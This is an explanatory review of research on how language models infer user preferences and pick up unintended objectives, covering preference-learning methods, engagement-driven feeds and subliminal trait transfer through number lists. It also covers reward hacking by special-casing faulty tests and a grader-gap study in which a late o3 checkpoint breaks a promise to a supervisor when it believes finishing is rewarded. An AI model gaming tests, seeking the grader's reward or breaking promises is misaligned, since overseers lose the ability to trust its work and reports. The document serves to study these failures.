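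Fewer edits did not always mean a better description. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other sources. For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed 50% more editing. Results varied a lot between runs, so this is only suggestive, but it is another case in which a model may serve an aim better without identifying it more accurately.

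*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that trains the model itself on fewer than ten examples of a person's writing. DITTO assumes that the person's text is better than anything the model writes, and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. These assumptions produce a ranking without any human judgement, as the noise levels do in D-REX, and turn a handful of examples into a large set of comparisons. In a study where 16 people supplied examples by editing emails, DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves. The examples apparently contained preferences that people had not managed to put into words. But because DITTO ranks the person's text above every alternative, it would also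 treat a habitual grammatical mistake as a preference.

When people edit a draft, it influences what they write, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, start from text that the user wrote without one. Their method, PROSE, repeatedly refines its description of the user's preferences and checks it against several samples. With simulated users, it improved on CIPHER by 33%. The preferences in these tests include alliteration and archaic language. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) points out that such preferences mostly concern style rather than safety.

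Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of these methods on real and simulated users, and the real people were harder to learn from. When GPT-4o played the user, inferring preferences helped after one edited summary, but further edits brought no more improvement. In the human experiment, 30 people each revised ten summaries for children or for busy managers. Showing the model their past edits brought no significant improvement. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did improve results significantly, but only eight people tested that method, and all of them seemed to have just cut sentences without rewriting much.

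The summaries people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. The program detected that people had shortened the text but didn't record its length before and after, so its later summaries were no shorter. It also had no way to determine why people had cut a sentence. Someone who leaves a dull sentence alone may like it or may not think it worth rewriting, and the edit distance is zero in either case.

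### Clicks, viewing time and regret

Social media companies have far more behaviour to learn from than any writing assistant, since they record every click and every minute of viewing. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that even a company that sincerely wanted to make its users happy would often fail if it could observe only their engagement, because people choose partly on impulse and partly after thought, and engagement records don't separate the two.

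In a simplified version of their model, someone opens an app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 5 points to them. Every further post takes away 1 point in lost time, so on reflection they would leave after the message. But after each item, impulse keeps them scrolling with probability p, so they see 1/(1 − p) items on average. If p is 0.5, they see two items and gain 4 points overall. If the company finds more tempting posts and p rises to 0.9, they see ten items and lose 4 points overall. Engagement has risen fivefold, but the company would have the same record if the person had wanted to read ten good posts.

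In Kleinberg and colleagues' account, more engagement can be good or bad depending on what the company changed, since people also stay longer when the posts become more worthwhile. The company therefore needs to know why people stayed, and it can't learn this from viewing time alone. The same problem arises with the walker who passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, except that here the learner also chooses which temptations people encounter.

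Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a February 2023 audit of Twitter. They collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant and the latest tweets from the accounts the participant followed, and asked the participant about both. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones.

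The researchers also ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people less from the other side. People may endorse or regret that result, so stated preferences don't settle what people want on reflection either, though they do help separate posts people value from posts they merely can't resist.

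### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

These systems try to infer preferences that users actually have. A model can also pick up a trait from training data even when nobody can find that trait in the data.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that did not match a strict format, so the data contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student was much more likely than before to call the owl its favourite animal. The results later appeared in Nature. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for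 students of a teacher with no favourite.

The same thing happened with more worrying traits. A teacher trained to give harmful answers passed on this tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed it on through worked reasoning, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

Several checks count against the possibility that the filters missed something. Merve Hickok, an outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, suspects that they did. But Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and found no sign of the traits, and language models asked to detect them failed too. The strongest evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model,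 but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists had contained some ordinary hint about owls, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to use it. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

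η · JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If a training step moved the teacher towards a preference for owls, the student's step moves the student in the same direction or leaves it unchanged.

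A network with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. It outputs a number equal to a + b and has a liking for owls equal to b. In both teacher and student, the weights start at zero. Training raises the teacher's b to 0.2, so its number rises to 0.2. The student then trains only on that number. Gradient descent raises its two weights equally, because they contribute equally to the number, and stops when each is 0.1. The student now matches the teacher's number and has half its liking for owls. If the liking for owls depended only on a third weight that did not affect the number, this training would not change it.

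The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many, so it explains why the effect can occur but doesn't predict its size. In practice the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models trained with LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A higher-rank add-on can make more complex changes. In one test, a Qwen student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and afterward in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training lowered the figure to 13%. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

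This limits how far the finding applies, but many developers use LoRA, so calling the finding an artifact may understate its importance. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the original GPT-4.1 results. A shared starting model may not always be necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

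Traits can even pass to a student that never sees its teacher's output. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write lists of invented words or numbers and trained it only on a judge's scores. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been made to favour one animal, such as the elephant. Because the student's preferences would also change for unrelated reasons, the researchers compared it with a student whose judge favoured a different animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference clearly shifted towards its own judge's animal.

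The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and often the student's actual choices hardly changed. But the experiment shows part of how the transfer happened. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed.

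### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A filter that checks only final answers can also miss something a reader could have seen. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In one experiment, a model learned to do this from answers that were all honest, although one would expect it to learn this from examples of cheating or from a score that fails to catch it.

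The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. For a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, a test might expect 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. Only a program that treats those inputs as a special case can pass. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased its solution 28% of the time. The researchers used an automated judge and manual checks to remove those solutions and keep only correct, general programs.

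The researchers then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt and trained the model on the honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than it had before training, and nearly as much as a model trained in the usual way only on cheating. When they left the encouraging prompt in place during training, the same honest solutions made the model cheat less.

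The cause is probably the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages and said it intended to pass them in about a third. In the example above, it considered working around the faulty test, then decided to write the correct function first. Training on the whole text taught the model to think about the tests without being asked, and on a new problem such thoughts more often ended in cheating.

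Subliminal learning could account for part of the effect, since the student was a copy of the model that wrote the solutions. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less, but still more than when they were trained with the original prompt. The visible reasoning therefore seems to matter by itself. The researchers did not run the obvious next test, which is to train on the programs without the reasoning.

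The researchers don't think this explains why leading models cheat today, and they tested only one kind of programming problem. But the result shows that even a perfect filter on outcomes is not enough to prevent cheating. A supervisor could have read the reasoning and removed the suspicious passages, which is impossible with the owl numbers.

### Irrelevant features in perfect preference data

Training data can teach a model to value the wrong thing even when it contains no hidden trait and no suspicious reasoning. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. It focuses mainly on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without first fitting a separate reward function.

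Moya and colleagues make assumptions that favour the developer. The worse answer in a pair is never labelled as better, and the supply of pairs is unlimited. The model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine how good the answer is, while others, called spurious features, only tend to accompany good answers. No combination of spurious features tracks quality perfectly, and training changes the weights only slightly. The researchers prove that, even under these assumptions, the model generally ends up with some weight on the spurious features.

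Suppose the better answer in every pair is better by one point. It is also one paragraph longer in three quarters of pairs and one paragraph shorter in the rest. At the first step, every pair pushes the weight on quality up. Three quarters of pairs push the weight on length up and the rest push it down, so the net push on length is half as strong. Two extra paragraphs then add as much to the model's score for an answer as one point of quality, so an answer that is one point worse but three paragraphs longer scores higher. A million more pairs in the same proportions would produce the same weights.

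This depends on the assumption that the changes are small. If training on these pairs went on forever, the weight on quality would keep growing while the weight on length levelled off, and length would eventually hardly matter. But developers usually keep a model close to its earlier version, so they stop training well before that point.

A model can also learn to weigh length when length doesn't predict the winner. Suppose winners are longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, but the longer winners are better by two points and the shorter ones by only one. Once the model has learned to value quality, it already predicts the two-point winners with fairly high confidence. Most of the remaining training signal then comes from the one-point pairs, where the winner is shorter, so the model starts to score short answers higher.

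The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways. The developer includes each tie in both orders, or picks the "winner" at random. If m is the model's preference for one answer over the other, the loss on a tie in both orders is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m))

This is smallest when m is zero. Since the answers are equally good, only spurious features can make m differ from zero, and training reduces the weight of those features. The developer doesn't have to know what they are, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

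The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to choose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to the convention centre determined which was better. Street number, lobby size and similar details were irrelevant, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's value. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel when that correlation held, when the researchers removed it and when they reversed it.

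| Training data | Match holds | Match removed | Match reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

More ordinary data would probably not have had the same effect. In a separate test on a neural network, accuracy with the match reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of a large training set.

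Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two answers. Training on the ties where the model had the strongest preference reduced its reliance on spurious features about as much as training on a larger random selection.

It is hard to know whether two options really are equal. Suppose a dispatcher marks two delivery routes as equally good because they take the same time, without noticing that one passes a school. Training on that tie would teach the model to ignore the school, which the drivers may have been avoiding for good reason. Training on ties teaches a model to ignore any difference the labeler fails to value, which protects against accidental correlations but can also erase an unstated preference.

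Another approach is to identify which features of a model's answers raise its training reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) compares versions of a model saved during training. A language model proposes plain descriptions of how the answers are changing, and the program keeps those that best explain the part of the reward not yet explained. On several widely used reward models, a short list of such descriptions captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case the list included a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. These descriptions show what raises the reward, but a model can earn a reward without adopting the aims behind it.

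### Testing which objective a model has learned

In all these cases, a developer who looked only at the training outputs would have found nothing wrong. The numbers were in the right format, the programs were correct and the model chose the better hotel. A developer therefore cannot tell from correct outputs alone which objective a model has learned, and has to test the model in a situation where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour.

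*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for one important pair of objectives. A model may do what its users and developers want, or it may do whatever it believes the grader (the automated process that scores its work) rewards. Both objectives produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what people want. The researchers therefore change what the model believes about the grader, much as showing the delivery driver the real travel times would change the driver's beliefs about the roads.

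Simply telling the model in a prompt does not work well, because capable models may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. Instead, the researchers fine-tune the model on invented articles and textbooks that treat the claim as an established fact. One copy of the model reads that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while the developer's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

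grader gap = rate of the behaviour in the first copy − rate in the second copy

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, explains why testing a single copy of a model is not enough to identify reward-seeking. A model that reads that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it to please the grader, because it assumes users like it too, or simply because it has just read about it. In the two-copy test, both copies read about two styles, and each has to choose between the one the grader likes and the one users like.

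The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained themselves, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. They also tested a model that others had trained to reward hack. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

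They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it cannot finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
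|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depends much more than the early version's on its belief about what would earn a reward. With the second belief, however, the late version looks more honest, so an evaluator who saw only that column would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

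The researchers had to choose in advance which objectives to set against each other. A small gap is evidence that a model is not following the grader, but the model could still be pursuing another aim that nobody thought to include in the documents.
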